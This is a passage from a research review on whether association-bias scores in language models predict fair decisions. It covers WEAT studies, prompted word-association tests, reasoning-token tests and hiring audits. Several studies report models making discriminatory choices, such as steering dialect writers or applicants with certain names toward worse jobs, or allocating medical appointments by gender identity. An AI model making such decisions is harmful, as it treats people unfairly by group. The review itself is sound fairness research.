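In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that researchers should not expect association scores to correlate with fairness. They call a model fair if it works equally well for different groups of users. An association score concerns words that refer to a group, and members of the group may rarely use those words.

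Their thought experiment involves people in the north, east, south and west of a country who all use the same vocabulary to express feelings. Southerners use "northern" as an insult, northerners use "eastern", easterners use "western" and westerners use "southern". A sentiment classifier trained on their writing learns to associate all four words with negative feelings. A developer then removes the association for "northern" to be fair to northerners. The classifier gets worse at interpreting southerners' writing and no better at interpreting northerners' writing, since northerners never use the word.

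Debiasing would help a group's members as users only if they used the words for their own group more often than other people do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the In-Group Affinity Assumption and cite research that contradicts it. For example, Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans do, and the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a Chinese social media user is a young woman. The one exception they accept is slurs that the group has reclaimed.

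They also compared 13 language models, mostly versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Three association scores, two of them based on the WEAT, measured the link between gender and occupations. To measure fairness, they tested whether the models' predictions for a missing word matched men's answers better than women's, or the reverse. The association scores often differed on which models were most biased. RoBERTa's smaller version was among the most biased on one association score but had the smallest gap between men and women on one of the two fairness measures.

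Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the direction of each correlation. Their published scores give correlations between −0.15 and 0.19 for five of the six combinations of an association score with a fairness measure (ignoring which gender the association favours). The sixth, which pairs one version of the WEAT with the second fairness measure, gives 0.61. With six comparisons and only 13 models, one correlation of that size could be chance, but the data don't establish that bias and fairness are independent.

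The thought experiment is more convincing, but it covers only unfairness to the people who write a text. It doesn't apply to unfairness to the people a text mentions, as when a coreference system misreads sentences about female surgeons. Cabello and colleagues say that their findings neither support nor contradict those of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who measured errors in texts about women rather than texts by women. The two kinds of unfairness also overlap in practice. A job applicant is both the writer and the subject of her CV, so a screening tool could treat her unfairly because of its associations with women, the way it handles her dialect, or both.

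### Newer language models

All the fine-tuning experiments above used models from before 2023. Developers now often adapt a model by writing instructions or examples into its prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Prompting doesn't overwrite the model's associations as fine-tuning can, so they might have more influence on the task.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) on Falcon, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They turned WinoBias into multiple-choice questions about which of two people a pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this difference twice, from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers (the intrinsic measure) and from the answers it gave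 to a full prompt.

The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in every model, and at 0.90 or more when the researchers varied the examples in the prompt. None of the prompts they designed to reduce bias worked consistently across models and tasks. On a separate set of questions, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

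The correlations for gender are higher than most in the earlier studies of language models, but a high correlation is also much easier to get here because both measures use the same sentences, model and scoring method. The result shows that a model's preferences persist when the prompt changes. It doesn't show that a general test such as the WEAT would have predicted them, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

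The correlations also compare occupations within one model. Between models, the average size of the bias across occupations gives a less tidy picture:

| Model | Intrinsic measure | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36.9% | 25.7% |

The largest model ranks first in both columns. The smaller Llama had the worst intrinsic score but came second with a full prompt, ahead of Falcon and Mistral. Four models are too few to estimate how often ranking models by intrinsic score would give the wrong order, but a correlation of 0.94 within each model doesn't guarantee a correct ranking between them.

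The strongest recent evidence for debiasing comes from *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025), which retrained Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give balanced answers to questions about gender and money, such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan. If a model gives "women" a probability of 0.30 and "men" 0.10, the researchers rescale these to sum to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.50. A fair model should have a gap near zero.

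Their training method aims to make the stereotyped answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely, while penalising any difference between the two and keeping the model's responses to neutral prompts close to the original. The penalty is meant to stop the first two aims from simply reversing the stereotype, a risk that Brunet and colleagues also encountered when they deleted newspaper articles.

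The researchers then used each model to classify people in three datasets on credit, employment and income. In some tests they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others they used it only to produce features for a separate classifier. They chose the most accurate version of each system before measuring fairness, so fairness could not influence the choice. The retrained models had significantly lower association scores, and in most settings their decisions also became fairer to women and men, without a significant loss of accuracy. Adding gender-swapped training examples, or instructions to avoid bias, improved fairness further.

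This differs from what Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa, and the match between the test and the task may be one reason. A question about who struggles to repay loans is close to a decision about credit, just as Katô and Miyao's job words were close to WinoBias. The models are also much larger, and the retraining changed their answers directly instead of removing a direction from their embeddings. Arzaghi and colleagues are appropriately cautious in describing the lower scores as "associated with" fairer decisions, because retraining can change more than a model's gender associations. A comparison with models retrained for as long on unrelated questions would help separate these effects.

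## Prompted association tests on chat and reasoning models

The companies behind the best-known chat models keep their embeddings private, so outside auditors can't run the WEAT on them. Embeddings may also be a poor guide to what a chat model writes, because after the model has learned from text, developers use alignment training to reward answers that people prefer and discourage offensive ones.

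Direct questions reveal little about bias in aligned models. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on three standard bias benchmarks and found almost no bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used the indirect approach that psychologists use with people who know which answers are acceptable.

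### The LLM Word Association Test

Their LLM Word Association Test needs only a model's answers. The prompt contains two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of 14 words. Seven of the words concern home ("wedding", "relatives") and seven concern work ("salary", "office"). The model has to write one of the two names after each word, and the score is:

bias = (home words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (work words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

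A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype completely, −1 means that it reversed it, and 0 means no overall preference.

The published paper prints this formula, as did the 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues). But the worked example in both versions divides by the length of each word list, not by the number of words each name received. In that example, Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets six of the seven work words. Dividing by list length gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Julia has four words in total and Ben has ten, so the printed formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35. The gap can be much wider:

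| Words given to Julia | Words given to Ben | Printed formula | Dividing by list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 home | 7 work | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 home, 1 work | 4 home, 6 work | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 home | 6 home, 7 work | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| None | 7 home, 7 work | Undefined | 0.00 |

In the third row, the model assigns almost every word to Ben, and the printed formula produces a fairly strong stereotype score from a single home word. The paper doesn't make clear which version of the formula produced its results, and later researchers have used both, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

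The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, all of which have newer successors. The team used 33,600 prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, an average of 200 prompts for each combination of model and stereotype. The prompts varied in wording, and a language model wrote some of the word lists.

Averaged across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed a bias, all except the tests with Asian and Hispanic names. The words "black" and "white" produced the strongest results. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", a score of 1. In another, it assigned five of seven science words to "boy" and five of seven humanities words to "girl", a score of 0.43. The published test statistic implies a modest average effect over all the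 prompts, about 0.42 standard deviations above zero.

Larger models scored higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment may have erased some associations from smaller models but not from larger ones. Small models may also pair words less consistently, which would pull their scores towards zero whatever associations they had learned.

### Decisions that match the associations

The researchers then wrote a decision task for each stereotype, which they call the LLM Relative Decision Test. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, then suggests who should lead the one on weddings and who the one on management. In another, it decides which of two preschool children, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". A choice that follows the stereotype counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, so an unbiased model would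 average 0.5.

The published test statistic implies that about 61 per cent of the decisions went against the marginalised group. GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and applicants with White names for higher-status ones. GPT-4 missed most of the bias when the researchers had it check its own answers. The models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the word association prompts.

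Decisions were also biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the exceptions were different. The models showed no bias about Asian and Hispanic names in the association test but did in their decisions. For Buddhism and body weight, they had biased associations but made no significantly biased decisions. An association filter would have missed two problems and raised two false alarms, although these are averages over eight models and some effects are small.

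The association score was also an unreliable way to find the most biased models. It rose with model size, while decision bias did not. The two Claude models made the most biased decisions. Alpaca-7B and the smallest Llama 2 Chat had low bias on both tests, so the score did identify some of the less biased models.

Bai and colleagues measured how well associations predict decisions by giving GPT-4 the association and decision tasks in a single prompt and fitting a logistic regression. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high. If a score of 0 corresponds to an even chance, a score of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance. WEAT scores from embeddings also predicted the decisions, but less well. The WEAT and prompted association scores correlated at 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes.

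Both comparisons favour the prompted test. The researchers combined the tasks to match each set of associations with one decision, much as psychologists match a person's IAT score with that person's behaviour. But GPT-4's word pairings were then already in the conversation when it generated the decision, and it may simply have continued the pattern. Separate conversations would avoid this problem. The embeddings came from two other OpenAI models, because GPT-4's own were unavailable, so the comparison partly tests whether GPT-4's own responses predict its decisions better than another model's embeddings do. In a smaller check on Llama 3, whose embeddings are public, prompted scores also predicted decisions better.

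### Two objections

The decision prompts use the same groups and ideas as the association tests. A model that gives "wedding" to Julia in a word list will probably also give her the wedding workshop, and neither answer shows how it would assess her job application. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may make the decisions less realistic, but they defend it because earlier studies had compared tests on one subject with tasks on another. Katô and Miyao's coreference results support this defense, since the correlation appeared only when the words matched the task.

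Matching makes the test less useful as a filter, though, because a developer who knows the intended decision well enough to write a matching word list can usually test the decision itself.

The format of the decisions matters too. Employers rarely have to divide two jobs between two applicants. When the researchers instead described one person and asked GPT-4 for a yes or no, it showed less bias. Its average ratio of yes to no answers was similar for marginalised and other people in favourable roles (0.97 and 0.93), but still differed considerably in unfavourable roles (0.85 and 0.59).

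In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about the preprint, Jessica Hullman raised a broader objection. She argues that alignment training changes a model's responses to prompts like those used in the training but guarantees nothing about its responses to other prompts. With so many possible prompts, someone will always find one that reveals an unwanted correlation. There is no agreement on which prompts to sample, so the size of an effect depends on the tester's choices. Some correlations are also worth keeping, such as the link between women and yoga, if women do practise it more.

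Hullman's argument is a good reason not to read much into the size of the effects. The 61 per cent figure comes from decisions that the researchers designed to bring out bias, and real users might rarely ask for anything similar. The argument is weaker against the overall pattern, because searching for one prompt that happened to show bias would not produce a bias in the same direction on most of the 21 stereotypes. Hullman recommends focusing on tasks that are likely to occur, such as ranking CVs, and comparing the model with the alternative, such as human recruiters.

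### The same test given to people

If the test is a counterpart of the IAT, people who take it should respond automatically. A Dutch and Belgian team (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, November 2026) checked this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. They studied Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities. It includes words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages, such as *doekoe* for money (*geld* in standard Dutch).

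In an ordinary IAT, 83 Dutch speakers strongly associated Straattaal words with names like Samira and standard words with names like Laura (an average D of 0.99). The researchers then gave seven language models the Word Association Test, with little or no reasoning before the answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 mini and two Gemma 3 models scored between 0.41 and 0.67. Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

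Finally, they gave the same word association task to 40 people, four times each. The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 tests the person sorted every word according to the stereotype. Participants had probably noticed that half of the words were Straattaal and applied one rule to all of them. The task has no time limit to prevent this. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the task mainly measures explicit attitudes indirectly.

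The researchers have good evidence that the task allows deliberate answers, but weaker evidence that it measures explicit attitudes. People's scores did not correlate significantly with their direct ratings of Straattaal, although so many scores were perfect that there was little variation to correlate. Models' scores did correlate with their direct ratings (0.58 when the prompt did not name the groups). The researchers suggest that both tasks may draw on the same learned associations in a model, which has no known equivalent of the human division between automatic and deliberate thought.

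A developer can use a score without calling it implicit. But if the test works much like a direct question, training could teach a model to answer it acceptably, as has already happened with direct questions, without changing the model's decisions. A high score for Straattaal also doesn't prove prejudice, because Straattaal developed in contact with migrant languages. The models' direct ratings are more worrying because most also linked Straattaal with a lower social class.

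### Dialect speakers and transgender patients

Researchers have extended the paired tests to groups that the original 21 stereotypes left out. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Each prompt described two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect such as Bavarian. Some prompts named the dialect, and others only showed a passage written in it. The team took the passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects and translated them into standard German so that both writers expressed the same content.

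All ten models linked dialect writers with negative adjectives such as "uneducated". In the decision task, models tended to send the dialect writer to a stall recruiting farmworkers and the other writer to one recruiting psychiatrists. Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing it, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier work on race. One possible reason is that alignment training has dealt mainly with race and gender and very little with regional dialects.

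Friendliness is a difficult trait for an association filter. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models associated them with unfriendly adjectives. The models' decisions followed human stereotypes more consistently, so the associations and decisions seem to have shown opposite biases.

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, found a similar problem in a medical setting. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, smaller versions of all three, and Llama 3 70B, in English and Spanish. In most categories, the models assigned more of the negative words to "transgender" and more of the positive ones to "cisgender" (not transgender). The bias was most consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

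The models then had to give a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender. The researchers used 100 pairs and presented each in both orders, because a model may favour the patient listed first. The GPT and Gemini models gave more appointments for HIV tests, other sexual health tests and mental health care to transgender patients. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. Adding symptoms of equal urgency to both profiles reduced these preferences but did not remove them.

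A general association between "transgender" and negative words could not have predicted both results, because which patient gets the appointment depends on what the appointment is for. The preferences look more like specific stereotypes about which illnesses transgender people have, and a developer would have to test for those separately.

### When "black" is read as a colour

In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the words "black" and "white" produced much stronger results than African names did. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, using 9,232 prompts to test whether the model associated "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed with such a link, and in implicit prompts, they had it pair the words itself.

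Alignment reduced agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent, but increased the share of stereotyped pairings in the implicit prompts from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent (50 would be unbiased). When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's figure was 38.5 per cent, a slight bias in the other direction. When they said the words were colours, the figure was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as with no explanation.

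This suggested that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. To check, the team looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching. They ran an association prompt and saved the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) for "black" and "white". They then inserted these into a second prompt, which asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour, and measured how the probability of each answer changed:

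race-blind score = change in probability of "colour" − change in probability of "race"

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Model before alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in an association prompt | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model represented the ambiguous words almost exactly as it represented colours. Sun and colleagues argue that it therefore didn't apply what it had learned in alignment about avoiding racial stereotypes.

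Their remedy is to make the model more aware of race. In one experiment, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race. The share of stereotyped pairings in the 8B model fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous questions received answers about race. Fine-tuning only the early layers reduced the share to 42.3 per cent, and agreement with explicit stereotypes fell from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. This version failed to give a clear answer to 3.7 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. Fine-tuning all the layers raised this to 16.8 per cent.

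The activation experiment is a cleaner test of the explanation than the fine-tuning experiment because it changes only how the model represents two words. The fine-tuning examples also described racial inequality, so they may have directly taught the model to avoid stereotypes.

If a model pairs "black" with "unpleasant" because it interprets "black" as a colour, its score may have little to do with how it treats Black people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for offensive output but poor for predicting discrimination against applicants, whose names would be in the model's input. A developer concerned with hiring should at least repeat the test with names, because the two versions would have led to opposite conclusions on this aligned Llama model.

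### Counting reasoning tokens

Testers can measure how much reasoning a reasoning model does to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Lee and Lai (2025) used this measure in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* to build a closer copy of the IAT. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Lai describes the study in *When AI Hesitates*.

Each prompt lists the words for two groups and two attributes and then gives a rule, such as "men go with career and women go with family". The model has to sort one word, such as "Steve", by this rule. In the incompatible condition the rule is reversed, so "Steve" goes with family. Both rules are equally simple and make the right answer clear, so any difference in the number of reasoning tokens should come from the pairing. The researchers ran ten tests based on those of Caliskan and colleagues, with 20 wordings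 of each prompt, on five models that now have successors:

| Test | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, young and old people | More tokens for the incompatible rule | More tokens for the incompatible rule |
| Three gender tests and two race tests | More tokens for the incompatible rule | More tokens for the compatible rule |
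| A third race test | More for the incompatible rule in o3-mini and Qwen3-8B, no significant difference in the others | More tokens for the compatible rule |
| Mental and physical disease | More for the incompatible rule in Qwen3-8B only | More tokens for the compatible rule |

On average, o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens for the incompatible rules, with effect sizes between 0.53 and 1.26 in nine of the ten tests. OpenAI reports the model's token counts only in multiples of 64, so individual counts are approximate, but this affects both conditions. The effects in DeepSeek-R1 were smaller.

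Lai interprets extra tokens as extra effort. This has some support from outside the study of bias. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and reason for longer when later steps conflict with it. "Steve goes with family" could create such a conflict. The harmless tests also fit Lai's interpretation, because all five models used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, which raises no safety concern.

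Other things also affect the token count, as the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. In 88 per cent of cases, its reasoning discussed whether the task was about bias, compared with less than 4 per cent for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. It mentioned the IAT by name 1,672 times. Lee and Lai think its safety training probably caused the reversal by making it hesitate, and so write more, before following a stereotyped rule. But this doesn't explain everything, because Claude mentioned the IAT nearly three times as often under the incompatible rules, where it used fewer tokens.

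A developer who ranked models by this measure would conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is biased against the usual stereotypes, when it may only have responded more cautiously to the task. A gap near zero would be just as hard to interpret, because the effects of conflict with an association and caution about a stereotype could cancel out.

Extra reasoning does not necessarily harm anyone. In a post about *Implicit Bias-like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee suggests that a model might make more errors about job candidates who don't fit its expectations, or judge them less favourably, but the study did not test this. Longer reasoning might also help such candidates, if the model uses it to correct an initial judgement.

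### Refusals and mistakes

Refusals complicate all these scores. In Lee and Lai's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21 per cent of prompts, gpt-oss-20b 19 per cent and o3-mini 6 per cent. Nearly all the refused prompts were about race. o3-mini refused mostly under the incompatible rule (about 85 per cent of its refusals), and Claude mostly under the compatible one (84 per cent). Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because refusals tend to be long. Including them raised o3-mini's effect size in one race test from 0.64 to 0.82.

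Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, deal with this by analysing refusals and mistakes separately. Their task also has right answers. The model sees a word such as "salary" and has to choose between two pairings, for instance "male and career" and "female and family". The compatible and incompatible versions differ only in which gender goes with career. The first stage of the analysis estimates the probability of a valid answer. The second uses only the valid answers and estimates the interference:

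ΔP = P(correct, compatible pairing) − P(correct, incompatible pairing)

Suppose a model is asked to sort 100 words under each pairing. Under the compatible pairing, it answers 98 and gets 97 right. Under the incompatible pairing, it answers 80 and gets 78 right. The accuracy gap is 19 percentage points if refusals count as mistakes, but 1.5 points among valid answers. The model's main problem would then be its refusals, which would need a different remedy than wrong answers would.

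In the actual tests, the three models gave valid answers more than 98 per cent of the time, so refusals barely affected the results:

| Model | Gender and career, ΔP (95% interval) | Gender and science, ΔP (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

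Each condition had 80 words, so Claude's gap of 0.086 amounts to about seven extra mistakes and Gemini's 0.017 to one or two. Newer models have since replaced these. The experiment did not vary the wording of the prompt.

The results for GPT-5 show how much the choice of test matters. A capable model can follow an explicit rule almost perfectly whatever associations it has learned, so a test with right answers may be too easy to reveal them. GPT-5.1, a closely related model, scored 0.80 on the Straattaal test, where it was free to choose. The subjects differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model that shows no interference will also have a low Word Association Test score.

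### Turning reasoning on and off

Many current models can answer with or without reasoning, and the setting can change the score a great deal. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the Word Association Test 50 times per setting on each of 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in earlier work. They divided by the length of the word lists. The average scores were:

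| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the first two reductions are significant. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so part of the reduction may come from other differences between them. Llama has no reasoning setting, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step instead. Claude gives the clearest evidence, because the same model was tested with and without reasoning.

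Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general, as it does in some pattern-learning tasks. They tested this with verbs that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore", which often appears near words like "peace", and "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning did not significantly change how models paired these verbs with pleasant and unpleasant words. Reasoning therefore seems to act on associations that alignment training has marked as unacceptable, although eight verbs are a small sample.

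Differences between the stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning lowered scores most for race and guilt, a notorious stereotype. It made almost no difference for skin tone, where the words "dark" and "light" also have ordinary meanings. The same ambiguity affected the aligned Llama models that read "black" as a colour.

A developer should therefore test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have. Even then, a low score might mean only that the model recognised a familiar kind of test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did. Apsel and Jones accept that reasoning models may score better on this task and still be biased in other ways.

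Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* and found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical choices, and that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias in associations. When Hirsch and colleagues had models explain their choice of patient, the preference for cisgender patients in gynaecology and prostate care often shrank. The preference for transgender patients stayed about the same in sexual health and sometimes grew in mental health.

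## Evidence from hiring and other realistic decisions

Bai and colleagues matched their decision tasks to their association tests, which made agreement between the two more likely. People mostly use chat models for other things, such as writing texts or comparing job applicants. A useful filter has to identify models that are biased in those tasks.

### Short tests and longer texts

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested models for stereotypes about gender and work, using a short test and three longer writing tasks. The short test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and added up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "boy") and of female ones ("she", "girl"). For the writing tasks, the models wrote about people in the same 40 occupations in bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imagined users of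 a product, and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation and task, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

For each occupation, let pₘ and p_f be the probabilities of male and female words, or the shares of male and female texts. Let pₛ be the figure for the stereotypical gender and pₐ the figure for the other one. The researchers averaged three differences over the occupations:

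neutrality = mean of |pₘ − p_f|

skew = mean of (pₘ − p_f)

stereotype = mean of (pₛ − pₐ)

If a model makes every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, it scores 1, 0 and 1. If it makes every nurse and mechanic a woman, it scores 1, −1 and 0.

The researchers ranked seven models by each score, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, all now long superseded. The rank correlations between the short test and the writing tasks were:

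| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But a developer who wants to pick the least biased model needs a strong link. The middle-sized Llama 2 came out as the least biased of the three sizes on all three of the short test's scores. It was the least biased in three of the nine comparisons with writing tasks, which is what random guessing would achieve. Among all seven models, the short test's choice was wrong in all nine comparisons, although random guessing would also have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong every time.

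The short test and the writing tasks covered the same occupations, so mismatched words can't explain these results, although they could explain some of the early experiments with embeddings. Results also differed between the writing tasks, with average rank correlations between pairs of tasks of only 0.04 to 0.18 across nine models. A developer who tested a model on bedtime stories would therefore learn very little about bias in its English exercises.

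### CVs ranked by similarity

An association score is most likely to predict a system's decisions when the system makes them using the same calculation. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated a screening tool like this, which ranks CVs by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each CV and the job description.

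They used three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B, with 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names to the CVs, 20 for each combination of race and gender, and selected the most similar 10 per cent for each job description. For each model and occupation, they then tested whether the selected CVs were evenly divided between the groups:

| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
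|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

The percentages are shares of tests with a statistically significant difference. They don't show how much more often the tool selected one group, and a small difference can be significant in a large sample. Still, even a small change in similarity caused by a name can matter, because CVs from the right occupation were on average only 0.0437 closer to a job description than CVs from the wrong one.

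The result for race reversed when Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, with the tool favouring Black names in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The White names in the table were about 5.5 times as common in a large text corpus as the Black names, roughly in line with the American population. The reversal fits the evidence that word frequency affects embeddings. The names in the table are a better guide to who would lose out among real applicants, whatever the cause, while equally common names are a better test of whether race itself matters. Neither comparison is exact, because the corpus counts must include the month for "May" and the state for "Virginia".

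Wilson and Caliskan did not compare the selections with an association score, but a standard test of gender and occupation would probably have predicted some of them wrongly. Women hold 15.4 per cent of the jobs in the study's engineering category, yet engineering was one of the three occupations in which a model favoured female names.

### Hiring audits of chat models

Audits of chat models use the method of Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, in which only the applicant's name changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They built 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, one with a Black name and one with a White name, for 6,006 real job advertisements. They also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs. For five of the models, the gaps in interview rates were:

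| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Men minus women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White candidates or men. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found in a field experiment with 108 large American employers. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black candidates, though two of these results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gaps were 3.01 points favouring Black candidates (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points favouring women (Claude 3 Haiku).

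Gao and colleagues think that changes in alignment training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not compare models before and after alignment.

An association filter could easily get the direction of these biases wrong, especially if it used the words "black" and "white". Sun and colleagues got opposite results with those words and with names, and their result with names is closer to how the newer models treated applicants. Gao and colleagues did not run association tests on their 14 models, so their data can't show whether association scores would have ranked the models correctly.

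The average gap also understates how many decisions depended on a name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the White one. If the two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but the model would still have rejected thousands of candidates while offering an interview to an otherwise identical candidate with another name.

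Other audits have produced different results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by An and colleagues, which used more than 360,000 randomised CVs and found that leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. These effects could cancel out if scores were averaged by race alone. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found little or no average discrimination by Gemini 2.0 Flash against women or people with Arabic-sounding names, but recommends that auditors also examine how such traits interact with other features.

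*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to the same CVs without names. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the CV had a name, whether the name sounded Black, Hispanic or White. An audit that compared only the three groups with each other could have missed this.

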